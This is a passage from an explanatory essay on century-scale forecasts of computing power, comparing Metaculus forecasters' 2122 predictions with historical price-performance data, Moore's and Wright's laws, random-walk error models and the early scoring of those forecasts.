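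Whether budgets flatten affects the result more than when they do. Google's Minerva, the large model that the Pros used as a reference point in 2022, took about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train. If that figure doubles every ten months until 2025 and then grows by 1.35x a year, it reaches about 10³⁸ FLOP in 2122. If the slower growth starts in 2040 instead, it reaches about 4×10⁴¹, and if growth never slows, about 4×10⁶⁰. Assuming flat budgets therefore removes about 19 orders of magnitude even when the slowdown starts in 2040. These figures illustrate the Pros' reasoning and are not their medians.

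The Pros gave reasons why the two phases might not go as they expected. Developers could run out of training data in some fields, or find ways to use computing more efficiently instead of buying more. AI systems that improve themselves could also produce much faster growth, though the Pros were unsure how long it would last or how fast it would get.

### How much the agreement is worth

Metaculus reported that the Pros did not strongly disagree with each other about the largest training run of 2122, although they considered their predictions highly uncertain. It wrote, however, that the 2122 estimates for supercomputers "vary significantly".

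The Pros' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. Metaculus most often observed forecasters citing each other's comments and changing their predictions in response, sometimes until the group converged. This can be useful for short-term questions. For example, one Pro expected a little less than two exaflops in 2023 after learning from a colleague that new supercomputers often take months to reach full speed. Forecasters have few facts of that kind to share about 2122. People who start with the same chart, the same price-performance trend and the same related questions are likely to reach similar answers, whether right or wrong. Discussion also didn't catch every error, since the faulty cost calculation appears uncorrected in the final report.

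Metaculus (2022) announced that superforecasters from Good Judgment, another forecasting company, would answer ten of the same questions on Good Judgment's own platform. Comparing the two groups is a better test of why forecasters agree, because neither group could read the other's comments. If their answers were similar, shared discussion could not explain the similarity, though shared data still could.

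It is also unclear how much the Pros' adjustments improve on a simple extrapolation. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Superforecasters and specialists still did much better than members of the public. The algorithms' performance supports starting with a measured growth rate, at least over the few years that the test could cover. It gives little guidance on whether to add 18 orders of magnitude at the end of a century. The tournament's forecasts for 2025 were too high for supercomputers and too low for AI training.

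### Readers' objections

When the report appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was surprised that the ranges weren't wider. The reader thought many people on the forum would give more than a 25% chance to either a sudden enormous benefit or a catastrophe by 2122. Many of the ranges also seemed to widen only linearly with time. Another commenter replied that the questions excluded extinction and extreme economic collapse, which might explain some of the apparent confidence.

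For supercomputers, the gap between the quartiles widens linearly on a logarithmic chart because each quartile is assigned one constant growth rate. With rates of 1.3x and 1.74x a year, the gap is 1.3 orders of magnitude after ten years, 3.8 after thirty and 12.7 after a hundred. This is a wide band, so the criticism applies better to the shape of the forecast. Constant rates exclude a sudden jump or collapse, and quartiles may not show those possibilities even when a forecaster has included them.

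The reader also suggested asking people to predict how much the forecasts would change within five years. Someone objected that this would add speculation to speculation, but these predictions could be checked after five years instead of nearly a century, and would at least show whether forecasters know how unstable their estimates are.

Another reader complained that the forecasts left out environmental limits such as soil depletion, declining ore quality, water shortages and biodiversity loss. They argued that technology could not improve efficiency forever, and that extrapolating past trends made it easy to disregard such limits. They pointed out that the share of materials the world economy reuses had fallen from 9.1% in 2018 to 8.6% in 2020.

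The objection is only partly fair to the computing forecasts. The Pros considered carrying capacities and physical limits, and one made a practical ceiling part of the base case. But none of the published comments includes a ceiling calculated from a quantity of electricity, water or metal. The Pro who expected progress up to 10⁴² FLOP/s did not estimate how much power such a machine would use.

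## Why forecasters bet on continued exponential growth

In their published comments, the Pros took their growth rates from past data rather than from a theory of why computing improves. Extrapolating from past data is easier to defend for computing than for most things, because computing has become cheaper roughly exponentially for about eighty years, through several complete changes of technology.

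### The long record of falling costs

The longest careful record of computing prices and speeds comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices with a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. A million computations by hand took 278 hours and cost about $460 in 2006 prices. By 2006 the cost had fallen by a factor of roughly seven trillion, to about $6×10⁻¹¹.

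Nearly all of that fall came after 1944, the year a statistical test identified as the break in the trend. Before then, costs fell by about 0.6% a year, which is within measurement error of zero. From 1945 to 2006, computing per dollar grew by an average factor of 1.6 a year. The early figures are uncertain because Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940. Estimates for the earliest machines vary by as much as a factor of three, which is small compared with the total change of seven trillion-fold.

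No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus compared their power by linking several tests, from addition speed to suites of realistic programs. Errors could have built up across these links. As a check, a colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the Dell was 4.7×10¹¹ times as powerful as a person, close to the linked index's figure of 4.1×10¹¹.

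Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, had earlier described a similar history in *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). By his account, performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. These rates correspond to annual growth of 1.10x, 1.35x and 2x. Gray thought progress seemed to be accelerating, but wrote that exponential growth "cannot go on forever". In his view, the industry had kept it going for a century by "inventing its way around each successive barrier".

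Gray and Nordhaus agree that progress sped up around 1985 but disagree about earlier growth. Gray estimates that growth was a steady 10% a year before the war and took off in the late 1950s. Nordhaus finds almost no growth until 1944, when it jumped to more than 1.5x a year, and then a slowdown from 1975 to 1985. Gray's history looks like steady acceleration, while Nordhaus's looks like a single jump followed by ups and downs. The case for faster-than-exponential growth therefore depends a lot on how one treats the prewar years, for which the data are worst.

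Extrapolation would have failed badly once, in 1940. A forecaster who drew a straight line through Nordhaus's data for the previous ninety years would have expected almost no progress, and by 2006 would have been wrong by about twelve orders of magnitude.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors in a given area of chip had been doubling every year. He later lowered the rate, and Moore's law is now usually quoted as a doubling every 18 to 24 months. The law describes the density of transistors, not the speed or price of computers. Computing costs had been falling quickly for two decades before Moore's observation, and from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18% a year faster than the law would imply, according to Nordhaus.

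Performance could outpace density partly because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each one uses about half as much power and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The chip therefore does nearly three times as much work without using more power.

Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Engineers could not lower voltages much further without transistors leaking current when switched off, so denser and faster chips would have overheated. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers added cores instead.

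Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and measured what this did to ordinary processors, or CPUs. They used benchmarks that distinguish how quickly a computer finishes one task from how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Speed on a single task started to improve more slowly around 2005. Total throughput kept improving at its old pace until about 2015, because extra cores help when there is work to share out. Averaged over four benchmarks, CPU computing per dollar grew 1.57x a year from 2000 to 2005, 1.23x a year over the next decade and only 1.03x a year from 2015 to 2022. (Coyle and Hampton's own figures are 19%, 9% and 1.4%, but these are base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than ordinary growth rates.)

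Graphics processing units (GPUs) did much better. Manufacturers designed them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model is similar, because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share it. GPU computing per dollar grew 1.39x a year from 2006 to 2015 and 1.21x a year from 2015 to 2022, so its growth also slowed, but much less.

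Whether computing as a whole kept getting cheaper quickly after 2015 therefore depends on what people wanted to compute. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much GPUs were used, so they tried several assumptions. Overall price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.04 a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, and about 1.21 if they made up half. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone training AI models, but a company running an old payroll program would have noticed hardly any improvement.

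Google went further in specialization with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), designed for machine learning calculations. AI chips also gain speed by using shorter numbers, since an 8-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry than a 32-bit one. The gains from shortening numbers will end, because a number needs at least one bit.

### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

The newest measurements show price-performance improving faster again. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it uses, so a switch to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement.

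The growth rate was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with one big step in the middle is fairly weak evidence about the long run, but a longer comparison also gives about 1.5x a year. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016.

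The figure could be a little high or low. It uses the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. It also uses a single price for most chips, so it misses later discounts. Nvidia's large profit margins add to the price of most chips in the sample, so a change in those margins would look like a change in technology. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a lower historical rate of about 30% a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks the GPUs used for major AI models, adds that better software often brings large speed-ups regardless of the hardware.

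The table shows the whole record since 1945 in the same units. The rates for computers come from Nordhaus, those for CPUs and GPUs from Coyle and Hampton, and the rate for AI chips from Epoch AI.

| Period | Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.57x | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.53x | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.44x | 1.9 years |
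| 1975–1985 | Computers | 1.24x | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 2.10x | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.84x | 1.1 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 1.23x | 3.4 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 1.39x | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 1.03x | 21 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 1.21x | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.49x | 1.7 years |

The growth rate varies a lot from decade to decade, with no clear upward or downward trend. Joining Nordhaus's series to either the CPU or the GPU series gives average growth of about 1.5x a year from 1945 to 2022, which is also the latest measured rate. Some of that agreement is luck, since the series measure different things. Still, anyone who assumed 1.5x a year at any time since the war would have been roughly right over the following few decades, though often wrong about the next ten years.

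The amount of computing in use has grown much faster than price-performance, because people have also spent more. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the total increase among the five largest models at about 10,000-fold. Data on leading developers' closed models have been sparse since early 2025, so the most recent part of this trend is the least certain.

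For the stock of AI chips, the rate depends on the starting date:

- The computing power of all Nvidia chips has grown 2.3x a year since 2019.
- The total for all major chip designers has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT.
- The most recent annual figure, from November 2026, is 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

These numbers are also large in absolute terms. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

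The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval spanning about a factor of two, and it does not subtract retired chips.

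Forecasters have had some success with these trends over short periods. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* started from a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and projected growth of 2.25x a year until the end of 2027, with 1.35x coming from more efficient chips and 1.65x from making more of them. This implies about 22 million after one year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025. But the match is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI thinks the stock tripled in 2025, so the forecast probably started too high and grew too slowly.

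These trends also can't all continue for very long. If the largest training run keeps growing 5x a year while the world's stock of AI computing grows between 2.6x and 3.3x, the 500-fold gap between the training of GPT-6 Astra and a year of the world's AI computing will close within 10 to 15 years. A straight line can therefore describe past training compute well but can't be extended to 2040, let alone 2122. Price-performance doesn't have this particular problem.

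### One S-curve after another

Ray Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* plots calculations per second per $1,000, starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. He attributes the steady long-term growth to a succession of technologies, each following an S-curve. As one technology nears its limit, engineers and investors turn to another with more room to improve. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, then to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expects overall growth to be faster than exponential, because better computers help to design their successors and cheaper computing attracts more investment.

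Nordhaus's dates fit the first part of this account quite well. His data include vacuum-tube computers from 1942 to 1961, transistor computers from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Each new technology arrived before the old one had gone, and costs kept falling as it took over. The same seems to have happened on a smaller scale with GPUs. Coyle and Hampton's rates imply that computing per dollar improved only about eightfold on CPUs between 2006 and 2022, but about seventyfold on GPUs. Progress on CPUs alone would have looked like an S-curve flattening out, while the best hardware for parallel work kept improving.

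However, GPUs use the same kind of silicon transistors as CPUs, so they are a new design rather than a new technology in Kurzweil's sense. Microprocessors have been in use for 55 years without being replaced, far longer than tubes or separate transistors lasted. The pattern therefore consists of about four replacements, the last in the 1970s, which is little evidence for a forecast that may need several more. There is also a selection effect, because a chart of the cheapest computing at each date includes only the technologies that succeeded.

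The physicist Theodore Modis rejects the idea of open-ended growth, arguing in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil described a "knee" at which growth starts to look explosive. Modis puts the knee at no more than about 13% of the curve's ceiling, and concludes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about one more order of magnitude of growth is left after it.

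Modis is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, but the tenfold limit is much less convincing. An exponential has no knee of its own. On a chart with linear axes, it always seems to take off shortly before the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. Someone plotting computing per dollar in 1975 would have seen a knee a few years earlier and, by this reasoning, expected at most about a tenfold further improvement. By 2006 the improvement was about ten-million-fold. Modis could answer that the true knee is where the S-curve begins to fall below the exponential, but the gap there is only about 10%, and nobody measures the price of computing that accurately.

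Modis also proposed a test. If change were exponential, he wrote, 2025 alone should have brought more milestones than the entire twentieth century. It is hard to argue that it did, even after a very eventful year for AI. But the result depends on who chooses the milestones. The test also concerns change in general, so it could count against Kurzweil's wider theory and still have little bearing on the price of a FLOP.

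Kurzweil and Modis both expect each individual technology to follow an S-curve, but they disagree about the total across technologies. Past data can't settle this, but two kinds of evidence could. The first is whether another technology replaces silicon chips. If silicon stops improving and no other hardware takes over within ten or twenty years, that would favor Modis. If another technology starts out worse than silicon, improves faster and overtakes it, that would favor Kurzweil. The earlier handovers suggest that a successor should be in some specialized use well before silicon stalls, so forecasters can look for one now. The second kind of evidence is a calculation of how far any technology could improve, which doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

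### A test of faster-than-exponential growth

A 2023 online analysis made Kurzweil's super-exponential reading precise enough to test. It added a recent $270 graphics card to the chart and fitted a curve by eye, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023. On this curve, computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential. The analysis described these numbers as rough, but its guess was that the improvement would be at least 100-fold.

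The argument was that a trend fitted to recent data covers only the GPU era, which is itself an S-curve, and so misses whatever comes next. The author claimed that anyone who had used a plain exponential at any point in the previous hundred years would have been too pessimistic. The table above doesn't support such a strong claim, because a forecaster who extended the 1985 to 1995 rate would have been far too optimistic about the next thirty years.

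Prices to the end of 2025 fit the ordinary exponential better than the super-exponential. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, with each chip weighted by the money spent on it, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The ordinary exponential, a tenfold improvement in seven years or 1.39x a year, predicted a slightly smaller rise of 2.3-fold. The super-exponential curve started at 2.1x a year and was meant to speed up, so it predicted at least a 6.4-fold rise, more than twice the actual figure.

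Performance per dollar has also risen by well under 6.4-fold for Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI prices at what Google pays its suppliers. These prices don't include Nvidia's margins, which could hide progress because the average buyer pays much more than a chip costs to make. The TPU v6e, the best value of any chip in the data, offers about three times as much performance per dollar as the TPU v5e that Google was buying in 2023, close to the average improvement for all chips.

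The 1,000-fold projection could still come true, since its deadline is years away and the analysis expected a new technology to provide the gains. But to meet it by mid-2030, performance per dollar would now have to grow about 3.7x a year, faster than in any period Nordhaus measured. Even the lower guess of 100-fold would require 2.2x a year. At the recent rate of 1.49x, the total improvement would be about 16-fold. Meanwhile, hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

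### What a straight line assumes

Exponential growth, a straight line on a logarithmic chart, is a sensible default mainly because it requires only a starting level and a growth rate, both of which forecasters can measure. An S-curve also requires a ceiling, which early data barely constrain. A super-exponential curve requires an estimate of how quickly the growth rate is rising. For computing, that estimate depends on uncertain data from a few prewar machines.

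There is also some reason to expect constant percentage growth. Engineers usually make proportional improvements to chips, such as shrinking transistors by 30% or doubling the number of cores. If these improvements arrive at a steady pace, they compound into exponential growth. But a steady pace isn't guaranteed, and in the past companies maintained it partly by assigning more and more researchers to each improvement.

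Extending the price-performance trend to 2122 assumes that new technologies will keep arriving after silicon and that no physical limit will stop the growth. At 1.5x a year, computing per dollar would rise by another 17 orders of magnitude by 2122, more than the roughly 15 it has risen since 1945. Extending the trends in training compute and the stock of chips also assumes that budgets and electricity supplies will keep growing.

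Finally, the forecaster has to assume that the chosen period is typical. The postwar average (1.5x a year), the GPU trend since 2015 (1.2x) and the AI chip trend since 2023 (1.5x) are all defensible choices. Even the confidence interval around the newest measurement, 1.36x to 1.66x a year, gives forecasts for 2122 that span more than eight orders of magnitude.

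## How quickly forecast error grows

An extrapolation can go wrong because the forecaster measured the past growth rate badly, or because progress later speeds up or slows down for reasons that don't appear in past data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how these two errors combine as the forecast horizon lengthens, and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies.

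### Progress as a random walk

Their model concerns *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift, *μ*, plus a random shock, *n*:

this year's *y* = last year's *y* + *μ* + *n*

An improving technology has a negative drift. For transistors the drift was −0.50, so each year a dollar bought about 1.65 times as many as the year before. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*. They are permanent, so if progress stalls for a year, the next year starts from the stalled level, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

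To forecast, one averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies by the horizon *τ*, and adds the result to the latest value. Averaging *m* shocks leaves a variance of *σ*²/*m* in the estimated drift, and extending that drift for *τ* years multiplies the variance by *τ*². The *τ* future shocks add another *σ*²*τ*. The total is:

error variance = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. At shorter horizons, future shocks matter more, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. At longer horizons, the error in the estimated drift matters more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Good computing data go back only about eighty years, so the drift error matters more in a forecast for 2122.

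Farmer and Lafond refined this in two ways. A forecaster has to estimate *σ* as well, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). That doubles it when *m* is 5 but adds only 7% when *m* is 30. Shocks also tend to persist, so they let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock reappear in the next year's change. With *σ* known, the variance is then:

*σ*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

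They found that a *θ* of 0.63 best matched real forecast errors. At long horizons, this value makes the variance of the forecast errors about 1.9 times as large as in the simple formula.

### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. More than half of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and the rest included transistors, hard disks, solar modules, DNA sequencing and beer. They then treated each possible past date as the present and used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year they had data for. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

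The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. Without persistent shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. Using up to 16 yearly changes improved the forecasts about as much as expected in theory, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also tried horizons of up to 73 years and found little change. But every forecast more than 34 years ahead is for American milk, which improved by a steady 2% a year. The milk series covers 79 years and the next longest cover 40, so the test is good evidence about twenty-year forecasts but hardly any about hundred-year ones.

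The choice of technologies also matters. In 1940, computing would probably have failed the test for significant improvement, and extending its prewar trend to 2006 would have missed by twelve orders of magnitude. An error that large would equal two standard errors only if *σ* were about 0.94, higher than for any of the 53 technologies. The formula describes how an established trend fluctuates, but gives little idea of how often new trends begin or old ones end.

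### The error after a hundred years

Farmer and Lafond estimate *σ* at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory. The table applies these estimates to a forecast 100 years ahead and gives all errors in orders of magnitude.

| Noise, *σ* | Yearly changes, *m* | Standard error, independent shocks | Standard error, *θ* = 0.63 | 95% interval, *θ* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
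| 0.24 (transistors) | 30 | 2.2 | 3.0 | ±6.1 |
| 0.24 (transistors) | 80 | 1.6 | 2.1 | ±4.3 |
| 0.38 (DRAM) | 30 | 3.4 | 4.7 | ±9.6 |
| 0.38 (DRAM) | 80 | 2.5 | 3.4 | ±6.8 |

The standard error of a ten-year forecast with transistor noise and 30 years of data is about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three. Extending the forecast to 100 years makes the error, measured in orders of magnitude, about six times as large.

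The last row probably suits the price of computing best. In natural logarithms, the yearly growth rates for Nordhaus's six periods from 1945 to 2006 have a standard deviation of 0.19. Transistor noise would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10 between decades, and DRAM noise about 0.16. At 1.5x a year, computing per dollar improves by 17.6 orders of magnitude in a century, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 24. Even the bottom of that range is a hundred-billion-fold improvement, but the model puts no ceiling on growth, so its forecasts can't be evidence that no ceiling exists.

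The 17.6 figure is a median. With a standard error of 3.4 orders of magnitude, the mean would be about 13 orders of magnitude higher, because a few extremely high outcomes would outweigh all the others. This is partly why Farmer and Lafond forecast medians.

The table also gives a benchmark for the forecast by the Pro who extrapolated supercomputer speeds. That forecaster's quartiles for 2122 were 12.7 orders of magnitude apart, while the random-walk quartiles are 3 to 6 orders apart, depending on the row. The comparison is loose because the Pro forecast speed, not cost. Still, ordinary variation in the trend produces a much narrower range than the Pro's, so anyone who thinks the Pro's range was too narrow has to argue from ceilings, catastrophes or breakthroughs.

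### Wright's law

The random-walk model predicts cost from the passage of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aircraft, related cost to production instead. He proposed that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Estimates in Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, imply a fall of about 45% per doubling for transistors and 23% for solar modules.

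*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with a generalized Moore's law (a constant percentage fall every year) close behind. The two perform similarly because cumulative production usually grows exponentially, which makes them equivalent. In Lafond and colleagues' transistor data, measured in natural logarithms, cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year and cost fell by 0.849 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of 0.494 a year, close to the measured 0.498.

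Lafond and colleagues also found that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

Over a century, the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law could make an enormous difference to the forecast. If Moore's law continued at its historical rate, transistors would become cheaper by another 21.6 orders of magnitude in 100 years. If Wright's law is correct instead, and factories produce the same number of transistors every year, cumulative production would rise only about 80-fold in that time and the cost per transistor would fall about 40-fold. For Wright's law to give the full 21.6 orders of magnitude, cumulative production would have to rise by a factor of 10²⁵.

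It is hard to tell from past data which law is right, because production has rarely stopped growing. Lower prices may also increase production, since cheaper products sell better. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. That favors Moore's law, though patents are a rough measure of experience. To forecast price with Wright's law, one must first forecast production, which depends on budgets, electricity and materials.

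Either law may be a better starting point than expert opinion. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which projections from experience curves were more accurate than experts' forecasts of energy costs.

### Earlier forecasts of computing

Long-range forecasts of computing hardware have a mixed record. In 1962 an engineering journal asked its contributors to predict the next fifty years, and one of them, Camras, expected a small memory pack holding 10²⁰ bits, or about 12 million terabytes. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, thought this would still be out of reach in 2047 without a new material. Gordon Bell's 1975 forecast was much more accurate. He expected a million-dollar computer with eight megabytes of memory to cost $8,000 by 1997, and by his account he was right. He also noted that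 his hardware forecasts had usually been too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic.

Bell and Gray considered it "safe" to predict that computers in 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as in 1997. They also predicted a 10 billion-fold gain if processing, storage and networks kept improving 1.6x a year. The safe prediction relied on an industry roadmap's projection of 450 times as many transistors per chip by 2010, after which growth of only 1.16x a year would be enough to reach 100,000-fold.

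Nearly thirty of the fifty years have passed. If "powerful" means computing per dollar, the rates measured by Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton, and Epoch AI can be linked to score the forecast:

- **GPUs and AI chips:** the improvement from 1997 to the end of 2025 is about 60,000-fold, so the safe prediction has almost come true two decades early. Growth at 1.6x a year would have given about 500,000-fold. Reaching 10 billion by 2047 would now take about 1.75x a year.
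- **CPUs:** the improvement was only about 2,000-fold by 2022, when the faster path required more than 100,000-fold.

Bell and Gray also expected a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second in about 2030. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, is rated at three times that on 16-bit numbers. But they extrapolated from general-purpose processors, which can do much more than multiply 16-bit numbers, so it is debatable whether the A100 counts. They got the scale of progress about right but didn't anticipate how much of it would come from specialized chips.

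Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2005 he predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain by about 2020, estimating the brain at roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the New Carlisle data center's cost, which includes buildings and power equipment, $1,000 buys about 4×10¹³ 8-bit operations per second in 2026, which is 250 times too few. Even if someone buying only a graphics card gets ten times as much, the forecast is still short by a factor of 25, six years after its date. If computing per dollar grows 1.5x a year, closing the gap would take another 8 to 14 years. The gap depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, however. Bell and Gray used 10¹⁵, and by that standard the graphics card would be short by a factor of only 2.5.

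The price forecasts from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, went wrong much sooner. Participants forecast the lowest price of one gigaFLOPS (10⁹ FLOP/s) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar compared their answers with a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and with Epoch AI's estimates of actual prices. By 2023, the estimated price was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. Such a forecast can fail early only if the price has already fallen below the interval, so the superforecasters presumably underestimated how far the price would fall. The comparison isn't exact, because it requires converting the price of a given speed into FLOP per dollar. But deep uncertainty about technology shouldn't affect a two-year forecast much, and the superforecasters had current prices to start from.

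### First results from the Metaculus questions

In the Metaculus question *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used*, 78 forecasters gave a median of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run of 2023, with quartiles of 1.3×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵. They gave an 8.5% probability to more than 10²⁶. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the median. But Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that December, used about 5×10²⁵. Counting Gemini Ultra, the outcome was 2.5 times the median and above the upper quartile.

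By 2025 the gap was larger. Applied to Minerva in 2022, the Pros' ten-month doubling time gives about 3×10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, but Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶, or 15 times as much. Applied to the 2023 median of 2×10²⁵, it gives about 10²⁶, still too low by a factor of five. The forecasts were too low mainly because developers increased their budgets much faster than the Pros expected. A budget can grow tenfold in a couple of years if investors are willing, which is hard to predict from past training runs.

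The supercomputer forecasts missed in the other direction. The table compares the speed, in exaflops, of the fastest machine on each November's TOP500 list with projections at two of the extrapolating Pro's growth rates, starting from Frontier's 1.1 in 2022.

| Year | Fastest machine | Actual speed | At 1.3x a year (25th percentile) | At 1.53x a year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
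| 2025 | El Capitan | 1.81 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

The 2025 speed comes from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Since 2022 the record has grown only 1.19x a year, less than the Pro's lower quartile. The 2026 speed is about 36% of the median trend. Using the random-walk formula with transistor noise and the 11 years of data behind the 1.53x rate, this miss is about 1.4 standard errors, which is not remarkable.

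The slowdown may have more to do with who buys the hardware than with how fast it improves. Xinhua reports that the November 2026 list had just 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in its history, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centers taking up new equipment. TOP500 (2026) describes LineShine as the first machine to exceed two exaflops with CPUs only. The forecasts on the training and supercomputer questions could therefore both have missed, in opposite directions, because money and chips moved from scientific computing to AI.

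The platform's separate forecast for June 2030 now looks far too high. To reach its median of 49.9 exaflops, the record would have to grow about 2.4x a year from now on, and reaching even the lower quartile would take almost 1.9x a year. When that question closed in March 2025, the Metaculus community still gave a 3.7% probability to a speed below half an exaflop, even though Frontier had passed that almost three years earlier, probably because some forecasters had not updated their predictions.

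### What a few years can reveal about a century

If forecasters simply update the trend, a small miss now greatly changes the forecast for 2122. The shortfall so far is less than a factor of three. But adding the four years since 2022 to the extrapolating Pro's historical average lowers that average from 1.53x to 1.43x a year, which cuts the 2122 forecast by a factor of more than a thousand, from 3×10³⁶ to about 2×10³³ FLOP/s.

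That revision deserves little weight. If progress in scientific supercomputers has slowed because AI companies are buying the chips, the new data are weak evidence of how fast computers could be in 2122. The opposite revision, for AI training, is no more reliable, because budgets can't keep rising at their recent pace for a century.

Early results rule out low ceilings more easily than high ones. A 2022 forecast that training runs would level off at 10²⁶ FLOP was wrong within three years, but a logistic ceiling of 10³⁵ FLOP would have had no detectable effect on the data so far.

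They can also show whether forecasters' ranges are too narrow, but only if there are many questions. Two computing measures at two dates give only four results, and the two measures probably share a cause.

Distinguishing between two long-run growth rates takes much longer. With transistor noise and persistent shocks, it would take about 16 years of new data for the difference between 1.3x and 1.53x a year to reach two standard errors. With DRAM noise, it would take about 40 years. The 2032 results will therefore come too early to show which of the Pro's rates is closer to the truth, and even the 2052 results may not be enough.

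## Diminishing returns in chip research and manufacturing

In the random-walk model, progress comes with time, regardless of spending. But chip companies have kept progress steady by spending more each year. If they can't keep increasing their spending, progress will slow even if physics still allows much more improvement.

### The idea production function

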